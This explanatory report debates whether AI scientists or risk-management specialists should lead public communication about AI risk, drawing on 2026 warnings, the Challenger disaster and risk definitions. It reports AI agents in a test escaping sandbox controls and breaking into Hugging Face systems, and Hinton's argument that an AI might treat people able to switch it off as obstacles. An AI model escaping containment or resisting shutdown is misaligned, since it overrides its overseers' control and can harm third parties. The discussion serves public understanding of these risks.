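# Who should lead public communication about AI risk, and which analogies help or mislead

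## What the dispute is about

Public communication about AI risk means telling citizens and governments what harm artificial intelligence could do, how likely that harm is, and what anyone can do about it. AI scientists, people whose expertise is in researching or building AI systems, have been its main public voices. Some critics think they are the wrong people to lead, because knowing how an AI system works is a different skill from assessing, managing and explaining risk. These critics would give more of the task to risk specialists, such as safety engineers, reliability engineers, risk managers and others trained to assess and manage risk across fields. The dispute is also about analogies. AI scientists have often compared AI with nuclear weapons to convey the danger, and critics say the comparison has distorted the debate.

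### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why on the social platform X. According to CTV News, he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

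Colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on alignment (getting an AI system's behaviour to match what people want), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another research lead, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but said members of Congress needed to know about them. He also had support from outside the company. The researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

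Coxon's full argument was narrower than the sentence that spread. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He had recent events in mind as well. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Some suspect that talk of extinction is a way of advertising a powerful product. Coxon answered that he had left before any of his equity vested, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*,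 pointed out that more senior people had already said much the same at least four times since 2023.

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI replied on 21 September in New York, at an event held alongside the UN General Assembly. The UN set up the panel in 2025 to advance scientific understanding of AI and inform the UN's own deliberations. A reporter from the news agency AFP asked the members about recent public statements on AI's dangers, Coxon's in particular, and New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reported their answers.

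Joelle Barral said that scientists should invest in the science to learn the limits of their knowledge, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Barral is a Senior Director of Research & Engineering at Google DeepMind and leads its healthcare work, according to World Health Summit's *Joëlle Barral*. Google DeepMind competes with both companies Coxon had left, and one of its former research engineers had issued a similar warning a week earlier. Barral's employer therefore had a stake in how the public took these warnings, much as Coxon's critics had supposed he did, though that does not make her point wrong.

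Maria Ressa, the investigative journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the panel, objected that people had long talked as if either "the killer robots are coming" or the subject did not matter. She called the truth "far more nuanced" and warned against turning it into ideology.

Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair and one of the scientists who developed the methods behind today's AI, asked speakers to separate what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate". He noted that experts remain divided over the extrapolations. He warned that anyone who shouts can be answered by someone shouting just as hard, and he wanted a rational worldwide discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

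News coverage presented the three as a single rebuke to Coxon, but Bengio at least shared a good deal of Coxon's alarm. In July the panel he co-chairs had made it a central warning of its *Preliminary Report* that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also cautioned that governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late. On 8 October, less than three weeks after the New York event, Bengio (2026) published an open letter urging researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, and asking whether they wanted to be part of an effort that "may be pushing humanity towards the brink". In November he told CBS News (2026) that "we're racing towards huge dangers". In September he had criticised a manner of speaking, particularly its failure to distinguish evidence from inference.

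Other prominent people disagreed about the substance. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the probability of the world ending by 2030 at zero and called the warnings irresponsible, according to *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (Chen, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that he shared the industry insiders' concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, as GDN Online reported.

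Hardly anyone in this argument was a risk specialist. The warnings came from AI scientists, as did two of the three replies in New York. The UN panel's 40 members include many computer scientists, a philosopher, a physician and an expert on children's rights, but risk management does not appear in any of their short biographies on the panel's *Panel Members* page.

### The statement of May 2023

The practice of presenting AI scientists as witnesses to the danger owes much to a one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. Its signatories held that reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction "should be a global priority", as should dealing with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. More than 375 people had signed by the day of release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coalition of AI leaders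 sees ‘societal-scale risks’ from the technology’s misuse* (2023). Bengio was among the first signatories, as was Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Barral's company, Google DeepMind. Hassabis had therefore publicly acknowledged the possibility of extinction three years before Barral spoke against investing in fear.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* persuaded people mainly through its list of signatories. Its single sentence contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. Its stated aims were to make it easier to voice such concerns and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts held them. The statement was therefore testimony about what certain people believed. Coxon's post three years later was also testimony, since it reported what the builders of AI believe.

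The Center for AI Safety also labelled each signatory on its page as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes Bill Gates and a member of Congress, along with people who had spent their careers on other catastrophic dangers: Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs; Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons; and the climate scientist Alan Robock. A reader skimming the page would see these specialists grouped with celebrities. The labels may reflect only the subject of the statement. The accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) credited pandemic, nuclear and climate scientists as part of the coalition, although its headline began "Top AI Scientists Warn".

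The same headline also strengthened the comparison with nuclear war. The signatories had ranked the risk from AI beside nuclear war as a priority, but the headline described it as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size. Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, took the parallel further and said that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb existed. In remarks carried by WRAL TechWire (2023), he also compared the signatories to atomic scientists warning about "the very technologies they've created", implying that their authority came from having made what they feared.

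Objections followed, some of them to the nuclear wording. *Today’s AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, called it "a misleadingly simple analogy". In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a group of AI researchers objected that attention to a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and the public from more pressing risks such as mass surveillance and disinformation. AI scientists have never agreed about extinction, and a list of signatures is a poor way to show how much they disagree.

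### Hazard, risk and related terms

Much of the quarrel turns on words that people use loosely. A gas boiler in a rented house is enough to fix their meanings.

A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, whatever the chance that it does. The boiler is a hazard because a faulty one can fill a house with carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that nobody can see or smell. *Risk* is the probability of a harmful outcome taken together with how bad it would be. Suppose that one boiler of this type in 10,000 leaks badly in a given year, and that a bad leak at night would kill all four people in the house. Multiplying the two numbers gives the expected harm:

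1/10,000 × 4 deaths = 0.0004 deaths per year.

Multiplying probability by consequence is useful for comparing one boiler with another, but it loses information. A large shared boiler with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 400 people has the same expected harm as a small boiler with a 1-in-2,500 chance of killing one person, yet many people would think the shared boiler worse. A full description of a risk therefore gives the probability and the consequence separately.

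*Risk assessment* means identifying what could go wrong and estimating its probability and consequences. For the boiler, a gas engineer inspects the flue, looks up how often the model fails and asks where people sleep. *Risk management* means assessing risks, reducing them and deciding who is responsible. It includes the yearly service, the carbon monoxide alarm and the rule that makes the landlord responsible if the service lapses.

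*Risk communication* is the exchange of information and views about a risk between those who assess it and those exposed to it. For example, a boiler engineer may explain to tenants what the alarm sounds like, and the tenants may mention that they taped over the air vent last winter because of the draught, which changes the engineer's estimate of the risk. *Framing* means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue so that audiences see it in a particular way. A letting agent may truthfully tell the tenants that the boiler has run for fifteen years without a fault, while a neighbour may just as truthfully tell them about a family two streets away who were killed by the same kind of boiler.

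By these definitions, the claims of September 2026 differ in kind. Coxon named a hazard and a date when he said that AI could kill everyone by 2030. He gave no probability, so a critic who thinks the outcome very unlikely does not contradict him. Hubinger stated a risk, with a consequence, a period and a probability, but he offered the probability as a personal view and did not explain how he reached it. Huang's figure of zero can't be compared directly with Hubinger's 10 percent, because Huang was speaking of 2030 and Hubinger of the next ten years. To tell how far apart they are, a reader would need estimates from both men for the same period.

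Writers also framed Coxon's resignation differently. Gizmodo (2026) introduced Coxon as a "doomlord" on a media tour, while Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, discussed the resignation in the context of computer security's history. Some commentators cared more about the effect on audiences. Forlini (2026), for example, complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had not told people what to do.

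### Three questions that run together

Deciding who should lead public communication about AI risk involves at least three questions: who knows the technology, who can judge its risks, and who can explain those risks to the public. For a gas boiler, the answer to each would probably be a different person. The designer of the burner knows better than anyone how it mixes gas and air, but may have no idea how often landlords skip the yearly service. An inspector with access to accident records can estimate the chance of a leak for thousands of houses without being able to design a burner. Either of them may be bad at explaining the danger to a frightened tenant.

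Public debate about AI tends to treat an answer to the first question as an answer to all three. Coxon's three years of pretraining models are good evidence that he knows how companies make them. They are weaker evidence about the probability of extinction, which also depends on how governments, competitors and users behave. Hubinger was answering the second question when he gave his figure of 10 percent, but his public standing rests on the first. Ressa's expertise is in the third, and she said nothing in New York about how likely any particular outcome was. Bengio knows the technology, co-chairs a body that assesses it and speaks to the public about it, so an audience can easily lose track of which kind of authority he is drawing on.

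The security specialists whom Hall interviewed suggest that their training is useful for thinking about AI risk but has limits. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents", and that better security practice might be a more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne was less sure that existing practices would carry over, because they were designed to stop humans, and 10,000 AI agents working together are a different adversary.

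Some people working in AI are risk specialists in the stricter sense. Malcolm Murray, head of research at SaferAI, previously led research on enterprise risk management and internal audit at the advisory firm Gartner and has two decades of experience advising executives and ministers, according to TRENDS's *Malcolm Murray*. His background is relevant to the second question, as Coxon's is to the first.

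The three questions are separate, but the answers depend on one another. Nobody can estimate how often a machine will fail without some grasp of how it works, and the boiler inspector has thousands of earlier boilers to count. No such record exists for AI systems more capable than any yet built. How much weight a person gives to that gap goes a long way towards settling which of three positions he or she will find convincing:

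- AI scientists should lead, because they understand the systems best and see new dangers before anyone else does.
- Risk specialists should lead, because judging and explaining risk is a discipline in its own right, and expertise in building AI does not supply it.
- No single profession should lead, because none of them can answer all three questions, and the work therefore has to be shared among AI scientists, risk specialists and others, including the people exposed to the risk.

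## The case for AI scientists as lead speakers

People who want AI scientists to lead argue first that those who train and test AI systems learn what a new model can do, and how it goes wrong, before anyone outside the company. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. Cryptographers could judge the finding once they saw it, but they had to learn of it from people at Anthropic.

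Insiders also run many of the tests of AI capabilities. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote in July that two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show AI agents finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software. Her comment accompanied *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, added that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Insiders therefore see new capabilities early, but they do not necessarily predict them.

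AI scientists can also correct technical mistakes. For example, people who hear that OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face may think the agents rebelled. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more mundane explanation in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said that the agents did what their operators had asked, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Dinaburg, a security specialist, described the incidents in much the same way, so such corrections don't have to come from AI scientists.

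### Warnings against interest

Supporters of AI scientists as lead speakers argue that warnings from the field deserve extra weight, because a scientist who says their life's work may be dangerous risks money, friendships and reputation. Courts in many countries also give extra weight to a statement that damages the person who makes it, because people seldom invent such things.

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known example. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and LeCun for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In 2023 he resigned from Google after more than ten years, saying he could speak freely about AI's risks only after leaving. That year he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 10 percent, and he later raised it. In October 2026 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next few decades at 10 to 20 percent,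 according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with *The Guardian*.

Hinton can also explain how this might happen. An AI system with a goal may work out subgoals, or intermediate aims, and he warns that these could lead it to want to get rid of people. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported this argument the same month Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators. The argument does not require the system to hate anyone. For instance, a system told to keep a service running might treat the people able to switch it off as an obstacle.

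Hinton's numbers are weaker than his explanation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected that the figure is not based on science or research, and that coming from a scientist does not make it scientific. Hinton largely accepted the point, answering that he was not making a prediction and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared the risk to a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. A month earlier, on the BBC's *Newsnight*, he had called 10 percent a reasonable-sounding estimate while admitting that nobody knows how to make one, as 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) reported. In the same interview he called an estimate of 1 percent silly, but it is hard to see how he could rule it out if nobody knows how to estimate the risk. His departure from Google is good evidence that he means what he says, but it doesn't make the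 number more accurate.

Bengio, by contrast, spent his career at a university and had no large AI company to leave. CBS News describes him as the most cited scientist alive, and he has used that standing to organise other scientists as well as to speak for himself. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI. LawZero depends on donors who take the danger seriously, which gives him an interest in the debate, though a much smaller one than a stake in a leading AI company would.

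### The Challenger launch

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a strong historical argument for listening to people who know a system from the inside. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applies it to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the source for the account below.

*Challenger*'s booster rockets had elastic seals called O-rings, which did not work properly in the cold. Engineers at Thiokol, the boosters' supplier, had foreseen the danger. Six months before the launch, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" and loss of human life. On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next day's launch was below freezing. Boisjoly and four colleagues concluded that launching would be too dangerous and argued against it for hours.

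Thiokol's managers at first agreed with their engineers, and the company formally recommended a delay. NASA officials on a conference call then attacked the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it. Lawrence Mulloy, a shuttle programme manager, asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Under this pressure, Thiokol's managers put their "management hats" on, as Boisjoly and a colleague recalled, overruled the engineers and told NASA to go ahead. The shuttle exploded after launch the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

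NASA's managers told the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, asked NASA's engineers for their own estimates, which were about 1 in 100. The managers' figure was a target rather than an estimate, but managers who believe they have met a target will act as if it were the actual risk.

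The shuttle's later history allows a rough check. It flew 135 missions in all and lost two, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003, or about one in 68. If the chance of losing any one flight is *p*, the chance of losing at least two in 135 is one minus the chance of losing none and the chance of losing exactly one:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹³⁵ − 135*p*(1 − *p*)¹³⁴

This comes to about 39 percent using the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and less than one in a million using the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA changed the shuttle after 1986, so *p* was not constant, but no plausible adjustment would make the managers' figure credible.

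The people closest to the hardware were right, and officials with a schedule to keep persuaded the company to ignore them. Price draws some rules for new risks from this kind of case. Decision makers should listen to experts as far as they can identify them, expect them to bring unwelcome news, and be suspicious when people with something to lose attack their motives. The events of September 2026 fit that description fairly well.

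But Price himself says that AI differs from the shuttle. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas the AI scientists Price had in mind were warning about machines that nobody had built yet, which would match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of tasks. NASA and Thiokol also had the authority and the duty to assess the engineers' advice, though they did it badly, while in 2023 no institution had that job for AI. The shuttle put seven lives at risk, while AI could put eight billion at risk.

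The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Price accepts this, and says the gap between their evidence and that of AI scientists is one of degree. The gap is still wide, because the engineers knew which part would fail and under what conditions, while AI scientists can say nothing that specific about extinction. It has narrowed since 2023, because many of the people now giving warnings train the models that worry them.

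It is also unclear whether the story favours AI scientists or risk specialists, since either group could equally claim Boisjoly as one of their own. He was an engineer judging how a component would fail, and Price calls him and his colleagues the safety team.

### Speaking as a body

A single scientist can be wrong or speak too loosely, so AI scientists have also set up ways to speak jointly. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisers. The contributors review research and make no policy recommendations.

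The 2026 edition, published in February, shows how its contributors separate evidence from extrapolation. They wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. They also reported that systems were getting better at relevant skills, such as working unsupervised, and that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use. They treated the likelihood of a future loss of control as a matter on which experts disagree, so a reader can accept the finding and the trend without accepting anyone's guess about the future.

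A yearly report goes out of date quickly in this field. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped their test only five months after the February edition. Bengio's group has published shorter updates between editions to reduce the delay.

The UN panel has a similar task. The General Assembly asked it for an annual summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any. Its members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, which matters in a case like Barral's. Bengio's request in New York applied the working rule of both bodies to public speech. The drawback of this rule is that careful writing spreads slowly, and no expert assessment of AI has had an audience like the one Coxon's posts reached overnight.

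Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at a US national laboratory, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control for military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, begins with how inspectors check a treaty. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles, inspectors distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons each gave off. No comparable measurement can show how an AI model will behave in a crisis.

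Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play the decision makers of rival countries in simulated conflicts. All five showed some early escalation, and most occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons. If two governments signed an agreement in good faith but handed some of their military decisions to such models, they could be unable to show each other that they were complying. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that current arms control cannot solve this problem. They want AI researchers and arms control experts to do the new research together, with AI researchers helping to lead the technical side.

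They also consider objections. Openness can expose a country's military weaknesses to its enemies, some scholars think arms control can make war more likely, and the treaty banning biological weapons still has no formal system of verification after decades of talks. They reply that these obstacles make the danger more urgent, which is a reason to try but gives little assurance of success. Their argument about how to divide the work is stronger. The models they recommend include the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the role of nuclear arms in world politics, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They also tell AI researchers to learn how arms control specialists think about verification and deterrence. Their paper therefore supports AI scientists as leaders of the technical research much more than as the main public voice.

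### When leading scientists disagree

Expertise in AI does not settle the question, because the most expert people disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the same prize for the same body of work. In late November 2026, Bengio was still warning of huge dangers. Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that people are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind. LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and no worry about extinction.

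According to Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October that an AI takeover is science fiction and that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. In his view, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge that people already have. He argued that developers can adjust language models to prevent dangerous answers, and that progress will come gradually across many fields at once, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and take charge. With suitable safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft.

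Other scientists can examine these arguments. The two exceptions LeCun allows, mathematics and software, are large because an AI system would need those skills to break into computers or speed up AI research. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fear the second possibility most. They wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Much of their disagreement with LeCun about danger arises because he expects gradual progress, while they think it may accelerate sharply. The comparison with jets also depends on "suitable safety standards", and the two sides disagree about whether anyone has such standards for advanced AI.

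Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, takes a similar view to LeCun. In an October interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He thinks such talk is harmless in private but very harmful once it dominates public debate. He was also scathing about young employees who resign. He said many of them are naive people from the humanities who do no engineering and claim to give up money although they already have their stock options. That description fits Coxon poorly, since he had a technical job and unvested equity.

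One reply to the objection is that the two camps have different burdens of proof. Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A scientist who says that extinction deserves attention therefore needs to show only that the chance is not negligible, while one who dismisses the risk has to be extremely sure, even after allowing for the possibility of being wrong. On this view, LeCun's "zero concerns" is the harder claim to justify, and supporting it would take far more than three plausible reasons.

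The argument shows that governments should not wait for Hinton and LeCun to agree, but it gives less support to the idea that either of them should lead. A member of the public who sees two Turing Award winners contradict a third has no way to judge between them, and counting two against one would be a poor way to decide. It would help to have an account of where they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. AI scientists are well placed to write one, but people from both camps would have to take part.

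### Speakers who work for AI companies

The other serious objection is about money. Companies that sell AI employ many of the AI scientists who speak in public, and most of those companies want something from governments.

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but it did not ask for a pause. Its signatories explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so many of the people asking for AI development to slow were leading it. Signing was partly against their interest, since it meant telling customers and investors that the product might become uncontrollable. But a limit that binds every company at once also benefits the leading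 companies, because it keeps them ahead.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council and a venture capitalist before he joined the administration, has pressed that point hardest. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported that in September he asked why companies needed government permission to slow down. After Amodei published a fuller plan at the end of November, Sacks accused him of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that a large laboratory with one family of models can pay the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that the same rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates usually reply that small models carry risks too, particularly when anyone can download and alter them. That reply answers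 the claim that small models need no rules, but it does not show that small firms could afford the ones Amodei proposes.

Amodei is more candid about his plan than Sacks allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he admits to "a real tension" in his strategy. He believes that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practice, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Instead he proposes a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. Governments could also block training or releases. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. That delay gives his warnings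 some credibility, but it also partly supports Sacks, because a company evidently can slow down a little without waiting for the US government.

Critics who favour regulation distrust the companies too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says but argues that all of his September proposals would benefit Anthropic. He is particularly doubtful about evaluators working inside the companies. If they earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company, and if the company matches those salaries, he expects them to depend on it. He adds that supervision inside banks works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's November plan moved towards that position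 by calling for a legal mandate, but who would pay the evaluators remains unresolved.

Sincerity has not made company leaders effective messengers either. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October lawmakers had come to see them as a political liability.

Defenders of AI scientists can reply that a speaker with something to gain may still be telling the truth. A warning is a separate claim from a remedy, so an audience can take seriously Amodei's account of what his models do while asking someone else to design the law. Defenders can also point to Hinton and Bengio, who warn of much the same dangers without drawing a salary from an AI company. Citing them answers the charge of self-interest, but it weakens the argument that AI scientists should lead because they have inside access. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no inside view of what companies have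 built since. When Anthropic's unreleased models found their attack on encryption, he and Bengio depended, like everyone else outside the company, on its decision to disclose it.

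## The case for risk-management specialists as lead speakers

Risk specialists argue that AI scientists pay too little attention to the people and institutions around a model, rarely have to defend their judgments to an independent critic, and have no agreed rules for deciding what to do when nobody knows the odds. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power learn to handle all three problems as part of the job. Risk specialists seldom claim to know AI better than the people who build it, but they think an AI scientist who announces a 10 percent chance of extinction is doing a risk specialist's work without the training.

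### The spectrum, the system and the stack

Malcolm Murray, the head of research at SaferAI, says people discussing AI risk should consider the whole spectrum of risks, the system around the model, and the layers of assessment, mitigation and governance that should protect the public. Each point helps to expose a kind of bad argument.

AI risks range from harmful images to biological weapons, as Murray wrote in AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025). People who forget this tend to infer either that AI is safe because extinction is unlikely, or that present harms hardly matter because extinction would be so much worse. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Franzen says he worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using it to oppress and kill one another. He may be right to rank the dangers this way, but the ranking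 doesn't show that the risk of extinction is small.

Researchers work on a much wider range of dangers than the public warnings suggest. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways of reducing some risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. A debate only about extinction leaves out most of these risks.

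Second, Murray thinks many AI engineers are "technology-first", meaning they reason straight from what a model can do to the harm and overlook the users, safeguards, companies and public bodies around it. They may then underestimate a risk because they forget that some people have strong reasons to misuse the model. For example, the claim that a model can't hurt anyone because it only produces text ignores the people and programs that act on the text. Engineers may also overestimate a risk because they forget how much practical obstacles slow any plan. They might conclude that an attack is coming because a model can explain how to make a pathogen, without considering that the attacker would also need a laboratory and materials and would have to evade the police.

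A formula that Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applied to the September warnings shows why the surroundings matter:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Here "hazard" means the probability of the dangerous event, "exposure" means what could be lost, and "vulnerability" means the share of it that the event would destroy. In the boiler example, a bad leak would kill everyone exposed to it, so vulnerability is 1 and the expected harm is 0.0004 deaths a year. An alarm that wakes the family nine times out of ten cuts vulnerability to 0.1 and the expected harm to 0.00004, without changing the hazard. When Benthall applied the formula to the extinction warnings, the exposure was clearly everyone, but the warnings named the hazard only as "AI", which is too vague to assess.

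Murray calls the layers of risk management "the stack". One layer is governance, which covers, for instance, who may stop a release. A company that calls its model safe because it passed some tests is treating one layer as the whole stack. The opposite mistake is to say that because nobody can calculate the chance of extinction, nothing useful can be done. Architects, for example, put fire exits in buildings without knowing how likely a fire is in each one.

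Murray's own suggestions come mostly from finance and large companies. Banks make one person responsible for each type of risk, and these people meet regularly as a committee to compare new threats. Many companies also have an internal audit team, independent of the managers it checks, and hire an outside auditor, so a weakness goes unnoticed only if both miss it. These are modest ideas, and none requires settling whether Hinton or LeCun is right about superintelligence.

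### A safety engineer between two communities

In 2026 a practising systems safety engineer who also campaigns about existential risk from AI described the systems safety and AI risk communities as increasingly distant. The engineer had designed safety arguments for complex systems, attended police-led investigations after failures, and worked on autonomous machines. Systems safety starts from the observation that serious accidents rarely have a single cause. They come from interactions between equipment, incentives and human behaviour, and each part may look acceptable to whoever checks it until conditions change slightly. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes safety as a property of the system rather than of its components.

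In the engineer's account, aviation and nuclear power became safer because they built institutions on the assumption that clever people will fail to foresee some accidents. Independent reviewers challenge the designers, named people are legally accountable for decisions, and engineers keep monitoring systems in service. AI companies, by contrast, still rely heavily on their own tests and policies. The engineer thought people would find it absurd to start up a new type of nuclear reactor on that basis.

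One person's experience can't show how common the attitude is, but others outside the profession have also noticed the lack of independent challenge. Freedman and Hadfield observed in Fortune (2026) that most expertise in the safety of the most advanced AI sits inside the companies that build it. They supported the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, because they expected it to create a market for independent verification and draw in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it.

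Low trust in insiders is a reason to look for speakers outside the AI companies. But if most of the expertise is inside those companies, an outside risk specialist needs either access to them or help from former employees.

### Khlaaf's charge against the companies

Heidy Khlaaf makes a harsher accusation, that AI companies have taken over the language of safety engineering without its standards. *Computer Says Kill*, a podcast that interviewed her, introduces her as an expert in designing safe systems for power grids, nuclear plants and weapons. She previously worked as a safety engineer at OpenAI. Although she is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, her argument rests on her training in safety engineering.

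To an engineer, safety means preventing a system from harming people, property or the environment in a particular setting. AI companies often use the word for alignment, or for limits on what a model is capable of. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) calls this practice "safety revisionism". The paper is mainly about military AI but also examines the companies' general safety policies. A system can do what its operators want and still be unsafe. For example, the paper cites the Israeli military's use of AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, although such models have a record of poor accuracy in Arabic. A mistranslation there could lead to someone's death even if the model were aligned.

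"Red-teaming" has changed meaning in a similar way. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to test whether staff detect it and how they respond. In AI, the term usually means prompting a model to see whether it produces harmful output. This can find faults worth fixing, but it is weak evidence of how safe the model would be in a hospital or a command centre. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements. Nobody certifies a "generic vehicle", but Khlaaf and Myers West think general tests of AI models attempt something similar.

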